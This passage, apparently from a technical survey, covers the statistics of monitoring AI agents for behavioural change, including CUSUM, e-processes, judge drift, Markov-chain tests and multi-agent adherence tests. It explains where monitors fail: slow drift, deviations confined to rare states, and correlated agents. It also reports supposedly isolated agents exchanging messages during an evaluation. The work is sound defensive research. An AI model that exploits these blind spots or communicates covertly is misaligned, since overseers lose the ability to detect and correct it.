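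The vanishing term is not small here. With a threshold of 13.8, CUSUM has a delay of about 3,300 calls, but by standard approximations for such sums its average run length is about 400 million calls. A threshold of about 7.8 is enough for an average run length of one million calls, and it reduces the delay to about 1,800 calls. The formula overstates the delay because it treats every call as a new opportunity for a false alarm. Under the reference policy, $W_n$ leaves zero only about 3,100 times in a million calls, and each climb from zero is one opportunity. An operator should therefore find the threshold by simulation or exact calculation and use $\ln\gamma/\mathrm{KL}$ as a guide to how the delay scales.

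The formula is also of little use when each observation provides a lot of evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that the 33 features it monitors supply about 3.5 nats per token. An ideal observer who sees the true labels would get about 4.6 nats per token, and the limit on delay would be 1.0 token, which is already the shortest delay possible.

### Which changes a monitor can detect

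Running CUSUM requires knowing $P_0$ and $P_1$. An operator usually accepts a whole set of behaviours and wants to catch many different deviations, and a procedure that can do this may not exist. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which one exists, provided the observations are independent before and after the change. A deviation counts as detectable if the worst-case delay becomes a negligible fraction of $\gamma$ as $\gamma$ grows.

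The answer is a *finite-block condition*. There must be a list of events, each concerning a fixed number of consecutive observations, such that every deviation makes at least one event on the list more likely than any acceptable behaviour can make it. The list may be infinite, but its entries must be able to be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose an operator accepts any agent that always uses the same email program, whichever one it is, and wants to detect agents that choose at random between programs. The operator needs at least two messages, because any single message could have come from an acceptable agent that always uses that program. An acceptable agent never uses different programs for two messages, whereas an agent that chooses a second program 10% of the time does so in 18% of pairs. Checking for such pairs can detect any agent that chooses at random, though detection takes longer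 the less often the agent switches.

The condition is sufficient because each event on the list allows a bet that gains on average under some deviation and never gains on average under an acceptable behaviour. The monitor spreads its stake over all these bets and starts them again at every observation, in case the change has just happened. The events must be numbered so that each bet can receive a positive share of the finite stake. The condition is also necessary. If some monitor works, its early alarms supply the list, because they are more likely under a deviation than under any acceptable behaviour.

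When the possible actions form a finite or countable list, as tool calls do, the condition simplifies to requiring that each deviation be at a positive distance from the set of acceptable behaviours. The monitor never needs to bet on more than two observations at a time. Betting on a single event about those two observations is not always enough, because the payoff may have to differ from outcome to outcome. If the operator in the running example accepts any share of unusual calls up to 1.5%, every higher share is detectable. If the operator accepts every share below 2% but not 2% itself, no monitor can detect an agent at exactly 2%, because acceptable agents come arbitrarily close to it. Accepting a wider range of behaviour also makes detection slower, as it does in a sequential test. With shares up to 1.5% acceptable, the classical limit for a 2% share at one false alarm per million calls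 rises from about 3,500 calls to about 18,000.

### Why average run length alone is too weak

Average run length is a mean, so a few very long runs can make it high even when most runs end in an immediate false alarm. For example, a rule might raise an alarm at the first call unless that call is unusual, in which case it waits for 100 million calls. If 1% of first calls are unusual under the reference policy, the average run length is about one million calls, but 99% of deployments get a false alarm at the first call.

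Ramdas shows that this weakness would break the characterisation. In one of the paper's examples, no finite block of observations can separate the deviation from the acceptable behaviours. A monitor nevertheless detects it with a worst-case delay of at most two observations, while its average run length stays between $\gamma$ and $\gamma+2$ under every acceptable behaviour. The theorem therefore adds a second requirement, that for every number of observations $n$

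$$P_0(T\le n)\;\le\;\frac{n}{\gamma},$$

and likewise for every other acceptable behaviour. With $\gamma$ at one million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 calls may not exceed 0.1%. Under this requirement the expected delay in that example would be at least $\gamma/2$.

CUSUM with a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ meets the requirement. If the monitor stops at its alarm or at call $n$, whichever comes first, the expected value of the sum $D$ is at most $n$. Since $D$ is at least $\gamma$ at any alarm, the probability of an alarm by call $n$ is at most $n/\gamma$.

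The requirement also gives a limit that holds for every $\gamma$, without a vanishing term. If $\mu$ is the expected delay after a change at the first call, then for a single reference policy

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)\,\mu+\ln\mu+1\;\ge\;\ln\gamma .$$

In the running example this means at least 1,420 calls, which is reasonably close to the 1,800 or so that CUSUM needs.

### A change in the system or a change in the judge

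An alarm indicates that the measurements have changed, but the cause may be the measuring instrument rather than the agent. Suppose a language model labels the agent's calls as unusual or ordinary. If the provider updates that model, the share labelled unusual may double even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies this problem in the evaluation of language model products, where a second model, the *judge*, scores the product's answers. Li uses an inexpensive judge to score every answer and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score a random 30%. For each topic and scoring criterion, an e-process tests whether quality has fallen. If the strong judge becomes stricter, the test may report a decline even though the product has not changed.

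To separate the two causes, Li adds 200 *anchor items*, which are answers that people scored before monitoring began. At every fifth position in the stream, the current strong judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor. A second e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. The answers and the human scores are fixed, so a change in the product cannot affect this gap, but a change in the judge can.

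The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or at most $W$ items after it. It is "system" if the main alarm comes and no anchor alarm has come by the end of that window. Each e-process has a false positive rate of at most 10%, so when only the product changes, the probability of a "judge" verdict is at most 10% for any $W$. The probability of a "system" verdict when the judge changes has no such limit, because it depends on whether evidence from the anchors accumulates fast enough.

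Li tested the method on two public datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries, with 1,498 items each. Every stream had 1,200 items, any change came at item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. One change replaced the strong judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scores slightly more leniently. The following table compares three ways to monitor the anchor scores:

| Method | False alarms, unchanged streams (answers; summaries) | Lenient judge detected (answers; summaries) |
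|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75%; 67% | 73%; 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%; 3% | 8%; 40% |
| E-process | 3%; 3% | 97%; 83% |

The z-test, which Li calls the industry default, compares the average gap in a recent window with its baseline at a 5% significance level. The test runs again after every anchor score, about 240 times per stream, with no correction for repeated testing. It raised an alarm in every stream whose judge changed, but the alarm came before the change in 16 of the 60 streams of answers and 10 of the 60 streams of summaries.

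Page–Hinkley is a variant of CUSUM that tests for a shift in the mean. Li set its threshold on 60 unchanged streams, which kept false alarms low, but the test missed most of the small changes. CUSUM's optimality applies only when the monitor knows the distribution after the change, so this result does not contradict it.

The lenient judge is an easy case for attribution because the main monitor detects only falling scores, so a judge that raises scores cannot trigger a false alarm. A harder test used the original judge with a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. In the 60 runs with assistant answers where only the judge changed, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in ten runs with $W=50$ and in three with $W=300$. For summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, it made this error in three runs with $W=50$ and in none with $W=300$.

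These results depend on having enough anchors. In a test on assistant answers, with the judge's scores artificially lowered by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and $W=50$, the method never attributed the change to the product. When Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one every 20 items, the method did so in 48 of 60 runs, because the main monitor usually raised its alarm long before the anchors triggered one.

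When the judge and the product change together, the method reports only the judge's change. Li recommends not trusting the main monitor until the judge has a new baseline. The anchor e-process also bets according to the average of all past gaps, so a long period without change would probably make it slower to react. The experiments do not measure this effect because every change in them occurs at item 300.

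### Gradual drift that breaks no rule

Many operators check each action of an agent against fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden tools. These checks can miss a change in how often the agent takes permitted actions. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) illustrates this with simulated agents that behave normally for 50 steps and then drift. In one scenario, the share of medium-risk tools rises gradually from 20% to 75%. In another, the agent delegates tasks through increasingly long chains of other agents.

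The rule checks recorded no violations. A second monitor compared the agent's behaviour with a fixed record of the first 50 steps, using a score that combines the mix of tools, their average risk and the depth of delegation. This monitor detected the drift 80 to 208 steps after it began in the simulations, and nine steps after it began in a separate test on a workflow platform. The abstract gives the range as 9 to 258 steps after onset, but its simulation figures are counted from the start of the run.

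Keeping the record fixed prevents drifted behaviour from becoming part of the baseline. A third monitor compared the agent with its own recent history instead. In the scenario with medium-risk tools, the monitor's score peaked at 0.39 and then fell to 0.27 as the drifted behaviour became part of that history. Such a monitor could miss a slow enough drift entirely.

The experiments show that this kind of drift is possible, but they are weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect it in practice. The simulated agents had no forbidden tools and never exceeded the delegation limit, so the rule checks had no violations to detect. The agents were scripts that drew actions from set probabilities. Most results come from a single random seed, though one is based on six seeds, with an average delay of 126 steps.

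More importantly, Fernandez reports no false alarm rate. Lowering any monitor's threshold can shorten its delay, so a delay without an average run length cannot be compared with the limits above. If the agent had switched abruptly to its final mix of tools in the first scenario, the divergence would have been about 0.8 nats per step, and the classical limit at one false alarm per million steps would be about 17 steps. The actual delay was 206 steps, much of it because the agent drifted slowly and so gave little evidence at first. In runs of 1,000 steps, the delays grew to between 286 and 752 steps. The theory in this section assumes an abrupt change, so we cannot use it to judge how close these delays are to the best possible.

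## One long run whose steps depend on each other

The calls in the running example are independent, but an agent's steps usually are not. An agent that has opened a spreadsheet will probably edit it next, and one that gets an error may retry the same call several times. A monitor can still guarantee its false positive rate if it uses the reference probability of each action given everything that came before it. If it instead treats dependent steps as independent, its stated error rates are wrong.

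### Dependence that the monitor accounts for

As before, $h_t$ is everything that precedes the action at step $t$, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the reference and deviating policies. A sequential likelihood-ratio test multiplies its product by $\pi_1(a_t\mid h_t)/\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)$ after each action $a_t$. Under the reference policy, the expected value of this factor, given the history, is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid h_t)\,\frac{\pi_1(a\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a\mid h_t)}=\sum_a \pi_1(a\mid h_t)=1 .$$

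Nothing in this calculation requires independence. The product is still a martingale, so Ville's inequality still limits the false positive rate to $\alpha$.

Suppose the agent in the running example makes its calls in batches of five, and the calls in each batch are either all unusual or all ordinary. The share of unusual calls is still 1% under the reference policy and 2% under the deviating one. A run of 1,000 calls now has 200 batches, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 15 or more unusual calls does so when three or more batches are unusual. Its false positive rate rises from 8.2% to 32%, and its false negative rate rises from 10.3% to 24%.

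The error can be even larger for the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). If the test counts all five calls in a batch as separate evidence, one unusual batch multiplies the product by $2^5=32$, and two in quick succession take it past the threshold of 100. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm is then between 20% and 40%, although the stated limit is 1%.

A monitor that accounts for the batches multiplies by 2 only once for each unusual batch. The first call determines the other four, so their factors are 1. The false positive rate stays below 1%, but evidence accumulates at a fifth of the rate, so the minimum expected detection time rises from about 1,180 calls to about 5,900.

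### Effective sample size

Operators often have no model of how the steps depend on each other and simply compare an average rate with its expected value. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent steps that would estimate this average as well as the run does.

Take $k$ independent runs of $m$ steps each, and suppose any two steps in the same run have correlation $r$. The variance of a run's average contains $m$ terms for single steps and $m(m-1)$ terms for pairs of steps. With $\sigma^2$ as the variance of one step, it is

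$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr).$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the total number of steps by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r} .$$

For example, an agent might write to a file in half of its steps and read in the other half. Some tasks consist almost entirely of writing and others almost entirely of reading, so steps in the same run have a correlation of 0.5. With 20 runs of 50 steps, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the 1,000 steps give about as precise an estimate of the average rate as 39 independent steps would.

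A monitor that treats the 1,000 steps as independent calculates a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, it raises an alarm when the share of writes is below 46.9% or above 53.1%. The true standard error is 8.0 points, about five times as large, so the share falls outside these limits in about 70% of audits even though the agent follows the reference policy.

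Longer runs would barely increase the effective sample size. With 1,000 steps in each of the 20 runs, it would still be only 40, because the steps in a run mostly repeat the same information about its task. Doubling the number of runs would double it.

A single long run can be informative if the correlation between steps fades as they get further apart. When steps $j$ apart have correlation $\lambda^j$, a long run of $n$ steps gives about as much information as $n(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ independent steps. With $\lambda=0.9$, a run of 1,000 steps is equivalent to about 53 independent steps, and a run of 10,000 to about 526.

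An operator who does not know the correlation between steps can treat each run as one observation and compare the 20 run averages with the reference. This is at least approximately valid if the runs are independent of each other, even if the steps within each run are not. However, the test is much less sensitive than one based on 1,000 independent steps. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of writes, the change must be more than 20 percentage points, rather than four or five.

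The effective sample size applies only to the average. A deviation that changes only the order of the steps leaves the average unchanged, so the monitor has to check the order as well. For example, an agent might choose between reading and writing by coin toss instead of alternating between them.

### Testing a Markov chain from one run

A *Markov chain* is a process whose next state depends only on its current state. An agent's run is a Markov chain if the agent chooses each action based only on the current situation, and the next situation depends only on the current one and that action. The reference is then a table of *transition probabilities* $P_0(i,j)$, the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. *Identity testing* means deciding whether a run came from this table or from one that differs from it by more than a chosen distance $\varepsilon$. The monitor sees one run and cannot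 restart it or choose where it begins.

Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017), in *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, began the study of this problem with a distance that reflects how quickly a run reveals the difference. If $P_1$ is the table of the actual process, let

$$M(i,j)=\sqrt{P_0(i,j)\,P_1(i,j)},\qquad \mathrm{Dist}(P_0,P_1)=1-\rho(M),$$

where $\rho(M)$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the matrix $M$. The Hellinger affinity, which bounds the smallest possible sum of the error rates from both sides, shrinks roughly like $\rho(M)^\ell$ over a run of $\ell$ steps. The eigenvalue therefore plays the same part as the affinity of a single call when calls are independent.

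Suppose the reference policy chooses between reading and writing by tossing a coin, while the deviating policy repeats its last action with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6. Both policies read half the time. The eigenvalue is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.4}+\sqrt{0.5\times0.6}\approx0.9949$, so the distance is about 0.005. The affinity falls to one half after about 137 steps, when the best monitor's error rates sum to between 0.13 and 0.5.

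The distance is zero exactly when the two chains share a set of states that a run can enter but never leave, and behave identically within it. In an example from the paper, both chains have a group of four states and a separate group of three, and differ only in the group of four. A run that starts in the group of three never leaves it, so no monitor could detect the difference, however long the run.

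The main result covers *symmetric* chains, in which moving from $i$ to $j$ is as likely as moving from $j$ to $i$. For a chain with $d$ states, Daskalakis and colleagues show that a test can give the right answer with probability at least 2/3 after about

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}+H\ln H$$

steps, leaving out other logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the *hitting time* of the reference, the longest expected time to get from any one state to any other. They also prove that some cases require a number of steps proportional to $d/\varepsilon$. Later work that Fried and Wolfer (2021), in *Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains*, summarise removed the hitting time, but its bound grows as $d/\varepsilon^4$.

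The test groups the steps by the state they leave. Each time a Markov chain visits state $i$, it draws the next state from the same distribution, regardless of what happened before. The exits from $i$ are therefore independent samples, and a test for independent samples can use them. A simpler approach would keep only steps far enough apart to be nearly independent, but it would multiply the required length of the run by the gap between them.

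Symmetry is a strong assumption, because it implies that the chain visits all its states equally often in the long run. Without it, two chains can be far apart in this distance and still take a long time to tell apart. For example, one agent might go through a fixed cycle of $d$ steps, and another might do the same except that it gets stuck at one of them. Their distance is 1, the maximum, but if the run starts at a random point in the cycle, a monitor needs to watch on the order of $d$ steps before it reaches the one where they differ.

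### Why rare states dominate the cost

Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, drop the symmetry requirement and use a stricter distance. For each state, they measure the total variation distance between the two chains' transition probabilities, then take the largest value. The reference must be *ergodic*, meaning it can eventually reach every state from every other and does not move in a fixed cycle. The actual process can be any Markov chain on the same states.

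Their bound depends on how often the reference visits its rarest state and on its *mixing time* $t_{\text{mix}}$. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of the current state is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of its long-run distribution, wherever the run started. If $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of steps spent in the rarest state, then up to logarithmic factors a run of

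$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\max\Bigl\{\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon^2},\;t_{\text{mix}}\Bigr\}$$

steps is long enough.

The test first counts the visits to each state and rejects the run if any count differs from its expected value by more than half that value. Otherwise, it checks the transitions out of each state separately and rejects the run if any state fails. The bound does not depend on properties of the actual process, because a process that visits the states at the wrong rates fails the first check.

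The term $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ is the number of samples that a test of independent observations needs, and here the samples are exits from one state. Since the only deviation may be in the rarest state, the run must be long enough to visit that state this many times. With 100 states and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 1,000 visits, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This takes 100,000 steps if the reference policy visits all states equally often, and ten million if the rarest state accounts for one step in 10,000.

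In this example, the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ determines the bound only if it exceeds 1,000 steps. Below that, the number of visits to the rarest state is the tighter constraint. Wolfer and Kontorovich also construct references for which any test needs at least $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon^2\mu_{\min})$ steps, and others for which it needs at least $d\,t_{\text{mix}}$, again up to logarithmic factors. These lower bounds match the upper bound when all states are equally common.

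An agent is easier to test if it can move to only a few states from any given state. For a random walk on a network of 10,000 states, each with four neighbours, a refined bound replaces $\sqrt d=100$ with $\sqrt4=2$, which makes the first term 50 times smaller. The number of visits to each state still matters.

A deviation that occurs only in rare states takes many calls to detect, even when its exact form is known. If the agent in the running example deviates only in a situation that arises once in 10,000 calls, an SPRT against the correct alternative needs roughly 10,000 times as many calls, or about 12 million. An operator who can safely create the rare situation in a test environment can avoid this wait, but must then show that the agent behaves the same way in deployment.

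Fried and Wolfer extend the result for symmetric chains to *reversible* ones, in which moves from $i$ to $j$ are as frequent in the long run as moves from $j$ to $i$. Their test needs about $1/(\varepsilon^4\mu_{\min})$ steps, so it again takes longer when the rarest state is rarer. It also assumes that the actual process visits each state almost as often as the reference does, with a relative difference of at most $\varepsilon/2$. An operator who knows an upper limit on the mixing times of both processes can drop this assumption. Many agents would not be reversible, however. For example, an agent that always plans, acts and checks in that order moves round the cycle in only one direction.

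All these tests require states that recur. A language model agent rarely gets exactly the same context twice, so an operator would first have to group situations into types, and the resulting sequence of types may not be a Markov chain.

### Adherence to a policy in a stochastic game

A sequential test does not need data from every state if the monitor knows the reference policy and has a particular deviation in mind. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop such a test for *stochastic games*. These are games where several agents act at the same time in a shared environment, and their joint actions determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The test checks whether each agent follows a specified policy, which may be a computed equilibrium. Testing directly for equilibrium would be much harder, because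 the monitor would have to know what would have happened over whole runs if an agent had acted differently.

The monitor keeps one product for each agent $i$:

$$M_{i,t}=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_i^{(1)}(a_{i,u}\mid s_u)}{\pi_i(a_{i,u}\mid s_u)} .$$

Here $s_u$ is the state in round $u$, $a_{i,u}$ is the agent's action, $\pi_i$ is its reference policy and $\pi_i^{(1)}$ is the suspected deviation. The monitor can compute each product without the environment's transition probabilities, because they cancel. With $n$ agents, it raises an alarm as soon as any agent's product reaches $n/\alpha$. Ville's inequality limits each agent's probability of causing a false alarm to at most $\alpha/n$, so the total probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$.

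If the deviation is unknown, the monitor can again average over candidate policies, or it can learn the alternative during the run. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) uses the learning approach for repeated games. The paper assumes independent rounds, but the false positive guarantee would also hold in a stochastic game if the monitor kept separate counts of the agent's actions for each state. Learning would be slow in states the agent rarely visits.

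For the detection time $\tau_i$, Gauthier and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_i]\;\le\;\frac{\ln(n/\alpha)+C_i}{\sum_s\mu(s)\,\mathrm{KL}_i(s)} .$$

In this formula, $\mathrm{KL}_i(s)$ is the divergence from the deviating policy to the reference in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the long-run share of time spent in $s$ when the agents deviate. The constant $C_i$, the largest absolute log-likelihood ratio of any single action, allows for overshoot. The bound assumes the run starts from the long-run distribution.

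The proof also assumes that each new state is drawn from that distribution independently of the state before it. This is a reasonable approximation when states change quickly, but the bound can fail badly when they change slowly. Suppose an agent alternates between two projects, staying on each for an average of 100,000 calls. It follows the reference policy on one project, but on the other, 2% of its calls are unusual instead of 1%. The average divergence is half of 0.0039 nats, so with $\alpha=0.01$ the bound is about 2,700 calls. But half of all runs start on the project without a deviation, and in those the monitor gets no evidence for an average of 100,000 calls. The true expected detection time is about 52,500 calls.

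Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, derive a lower bound that allows for slow changes. Let $D$ be the average divergence in the denominator above, and let $\omega(s)$ be the extra evidence the monitor can expect in the future if the process is now in state $s$ instead of a random one. Any test with a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ that is certain to detect the deviation eventually must satisfy

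$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)-\mathbb{E}[\omega(s_0)]+\mathbb{E}[\omega(s_\tau)]}{D},$$

where $s_0$ and $s_\tau$ are the states at the start and at the alarm. In the example with two projects, an SPRT always raises its alarm while the agent is on the project where it deviates, and $\omega$ is large there. This adds about 50,000 calls to the 2,350 that the first term gives.

The correction does not depend much on $\alpha$, so it makes up a smaller share of the detection time as the permitted false positive rate falls. Sethi and colleagues construct a test whose detection time approaches $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ in the limit of small $\alpha$, and extend the result to a composite null by using the smallest average divergence from any acceptable process. An operator with a slowly changing environment and an ordinary $\alpha$ can still expect the correction to make up most of the detection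 time. The false positive guarantee of the test for stochastic games does not depend on these results about detection time, because its proof conditions on the actual state in each round.

### Experiments with grid soccer and predators

Gauthier and colleagues tried the test on two simulated games. The first is a soccer game on a five-by-four grid, in which an attacker tries to carry a ball past a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. The reference is an equilibrium policy. The deviating policy mixes the reference with a second policy, given weight $\varepsilon$, that moves towards the goal 90% less often and retreats or waits instead.

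The equilibrium policy gives some actions a probability of zero, so taking any of them even once would end the test. To avoid this, the researchers changed the reference slightly so that every action had a probability of at least 1%. They ran 150 trials for each of five values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.5, with an alarm threshold of 20.

The average detection time grew in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as the theory predicts. For a reference distribution $P$ and a small share $\varepsilon$ of another distribution $Q$, the divergence is approximately

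$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\sum_a\frac{(Q(a)-P(a))^2}{P(a)},$$

so halving the deviation makes detection take about four times as long. The comparison checks only this rate. The researchers scaled the theoretical curve to match the measured time at $\varepsilon=0.5$, so the experiment does not test the size of the bound.

In the second game, three predators chase one prey on a ten-by-ten grid. The reference policy moves at random, and the suspect predator sometimes chases the prey instead. The monitor was not given this frequency, so it averaged the products for five possible values of $\varepsilon$. Detection time again grew like $1/\varepsilon^2$. In one sample run with $\varepsilon=0.6$, the average passed 20 after eight moves and reached 30. The average fell to 8 when the predator moved away from the prey. This drop does not cancel the alarm, because the guarantee covers the highest value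 the average ever reaches.

### Many agents with a shared model, memory or messages

The actions of copies of one model are not necessarily correlated. If each copy draws its actions independently given what it has seen, the monitor can multiply the likelihood ratios of all the copies. Suppose 1,200 copies of the agent in the running example all begin making unusual calls 2% of the time. The minimum of about 1,180 calls then applies to the group's total, so each copy needs to make only about one call before the monitor can be expected to detect the change.

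The single product fails if only one copy deviates. The other 1,199 copies each lower its logarithm by an average of 0.0031 per call, which together is far more than the deviating copy can add. Keeping a separate product for each copy, with a threshold of $n/\alpha$, solves this problem but raises the log threshold by $\ln 1200\approx7.1$ nats. Detecting the deviating copy then takes at least about 3,000 of its own calls, up from about 1,180.

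When agents share a memory or exchange messages, their actions can depend on each other, so the monitor has to include the shared memory and messages in the history. Suppose one agent makes an unusual call that doubles the monitor's product and records it in a shared note, and six other agents read the note and copy the call. A monitor that treats the seven calls as independent multiplies its product by 128 and raises an alarm. If the reference policy always copies such notes, only the first call was a random draw, and the correct factor is 2. To calculate the correct factor, the monitor needs a log of the note, a record of which agents read it, and the probability that the reference policy would copy it.

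Agents that are supposed to be separate may communicate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cyber evaluation. An observer therefore could not have counted them as 1,200 independent observations.

Even a weak correlation between agents greatly reduces the information in an average across them. If the actions of any two of 1,200 agents have a correlation $r$ of 0.1, one action from each agent gives about as much information on the average rate as ten independent actions. If $r$ is 0.01, they give as much as about 92 independent actions. This effective sample size can't exceed $1/r$ however many agents are added, so the limit is 10 when $r$ is 0.1 and 100 when $r$ is 0.01.

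The threshold of $n/\alpha$ remains valid when agents choose correlated actions in the same round, because the agents' false alarm probabilities can be added even if the agents are not independent. The threshold does require each agent's reference probability to be correct given the logged state and everything in earlier rounds. If the log omits a message that affects what an agent does, that condition fails, and keeping a separate product for each agent does not fix it. The operator can then treat each group of communicating agents as a single observation, provided there are several groups that do not communicate with each other.

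An alarm about a group may also identify the wrong agents. In another experiment, Gauthier and colleagues simulated 20 players of rock-paper-scissors, each playing against all the others. Fifteen chose their moves uniformly at random, and five played rock 60% of the time. The test checked whether any player could gain by changing its strategy. Most alarms were for the fifteen unchanged players, because they could now gain by playing paper more often. These alarms correctly showed that the group was no longer in equilibrium, but a monitor would have to compare each player's moves with that player's reference policy to find the players who had changed.

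## Two behaviour logs with no limit on memory

The tests for Markov chains assume that the current state contains everything that affects the next step. An agent's next action may instead depend on something it did thousands of steps earlier. The operator may also have no table of reference probabilities, only an old log from a time when the agent behaved as expected. The operator then has to determine whether the same process produced both the old log and the new one. If nothing limits how far back the dependence reaches, no method can do this reliably for every pair of processes, even with logs of unlimited length.

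### Stationary and ergodic processes

A process is *stationary* if the probability of any given pattern of steps is the same at every point in the log. The running example, in which each call has a 1% chance of being unusual, is stationary, but an agent whose share of unusual calls gradually rises is not.

A process is *ergodic* if the share of positions at which any given pattern occurs settles on the same number in every log as the log grows. Suppose an agent picks one of two email programs by coin toss and uses it for every message. This behaviour is stationary, because each message has an even chance of going through either program. It is not ergodic, because the share sent through the first program is 0% in some logs and 100% in others. If the agent has even a tiny chance of switching programs after each message, the share eventually settles at 50% in every log, and the process is ergodic.

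Every stationary process amounts to a random choice among ergodic processes, made before the log begins. Mathematicians call this the *ergodic decomposition*. A single log comes only from the chosen process, so assuming ergodicity loses little generality for one log. However, as Ryabko (2019) stresses in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, neither stationarity nor ergodicity limits how slowly the shares settle. If the email agent had a one-in-a-million chance of switching at each message, it would send about a million messages on average before its first switch.

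### The impossibility theorem

A *discrimination procedure* $D_n$ takes two logs of length $n$, produced independently of each other, and answers 0 for "same process" or 1 for "different processes". It is asymptotically correct if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\,D_n=\begin{cases}0&\text{if one process produced both logs,}\\1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This requirement is weak because it sets no error rate for any particular log length. Yet Ryabko (2008) proved in *An impossibility result for process discrimination* that no procedure meets it for all stationary ergodic processes, even when each log entry can take only two values.

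An infinite log contains enough evidence to distinguish any two different stationary ergodic processes. Their total variation distance over such a log is 1, so a monitor given both processes could eventually identify which one produced the log. A general procedure fails because it is not given either process and so has no way to determine how long to wait.

The theorem holds even for a smaller class, the *B-processes*. Their definition uses a distance $\bar d$, which is the share of steps at which two processes disagree when they are run side by side and coordinated to disagree as rarely as possible. For agents with 1% and 2% unusual calls, $\bar d$ is 0.01, because every unusual call of the first can coincide with one of the second. A process is a B-process if Markov processes with finite memory and no fixed cycle can approximate it as closely as desired in this distance.

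A B-process can have unlimited memory. Morvai and Weiss (2005) describe a three-state chain that could model an agent that checks its work, edits, then saves, and after each save either checks or edits again with equal probability. If the log records only whether each step was a check, the number of other steps between two checks is always even. Predicting the next entry therefore requires knowing whether the number of entries since the last check, which may be arbitrarily far back, is odd or even.

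### How the proof defeats any procedure

The proof takes an arbitrary procedure and constructs a process on which the procedure's answers never converge. The process is built from a hidden counter. At each step, the counter returns to zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise rises by one, and the log shows a symbol that depends on the counter's value.

In the simplest version, the process always writes 1. Two logs of this process are identical, so a correct procedure must output "different" less than 10% of the time once the logs reach some length $t_0$.

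Next, Ryabko chooses a level so high that a counter starting at zero cannot reach it in $t_0$ steps. One new process outputs 0 above this level, and another still outputs 1 everywhere. These processes differ, so at some greater length $t_1$ the procedure must return "different" more than 90% of the time.

Ryabko then merges the two into a single process with a switch that determines whether it writes 0 or 1 above the level. The switch keeps its position until the counter passes a second, higher level, which it cannot reach within $t_1$ steps. A coin toss then sets the switch again. In two logs from this merged process, the switches start in different positions half the time. Up to length $t_1$, those logs look as if they came from the two different processes, so the procedure often answers "different" although one process produced both. With longer logs the procedure must return to "same",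 and the construction repeats at higher levels.

In the limit of these constructions, the procedure answers "different" with probability below 29% at infinitely many lengths and above 35% at infinitely many others. These bounds allow for the 19% chance that at least one counter does not start at zero. If the counter resets with probability 0.99 and the procedure must be right 99% of the time at each stage, the bounds become 3% and 48%.

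The construction relies on extremely rare events. If $t_0$ is 100, the process that can write 0 does so about once in $10^{103}$ steps. No real log would contain a 0, so the proof rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't show that typical pairs of agents are hard to tell apart.

### A fixed false positive rate

A much simpler process makes detection difficult at ordinary log lengths if the monitor must keep its false positive rate below a fixed limit. If the email agent's chance of switching programs is small enough, two of its logs will probably each use one program throughout. The four combinations of programs are about equally likely, and the logs use different programs in two of them.

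A monitor with a 5% false positive rate can therefore raise an alarm on those two combinations at most 10% of the time on average. Two agents that permanently use different programs produce logs that look the same as those combinations, so the monitor misses the difference at least 90% of the time. Longer logs do not help, because the 5% limit on false positives must also hold for agents that switch programs even less often.

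The email agent is a Markov chain whose next choice depends only on its last one, so limiting memory does not solve this problem. It does allow a weaker guarantee, a test whose answer is correct in the limit. Ryabko notes that such a test is possible because the influence of an ergodic Markov chain's starting state fades exponentially fast. The rate differs between chains, so no single log length is enough for all of them.

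### Estimating a distance

For general stationary ergodic processes, a monitor can still estimate how far apart two of them are. The *distributional distance* compares the probabilities of all patterns and gives less weight to longer ones:

$$d(\rho_1,\rho_2)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k(k+1)}\sum_{B}\lvert\rho_1(B)-\rho_2(B)\rvert .$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the processes, and $B$ runs over all patterns of length $k$. The distance lies between 0 and 2. It is about 0.77 between an agent that strictly alternates reading and writing and one that chooses between them by tossing a coin. Only patterns of two or more steps contribute to this value.

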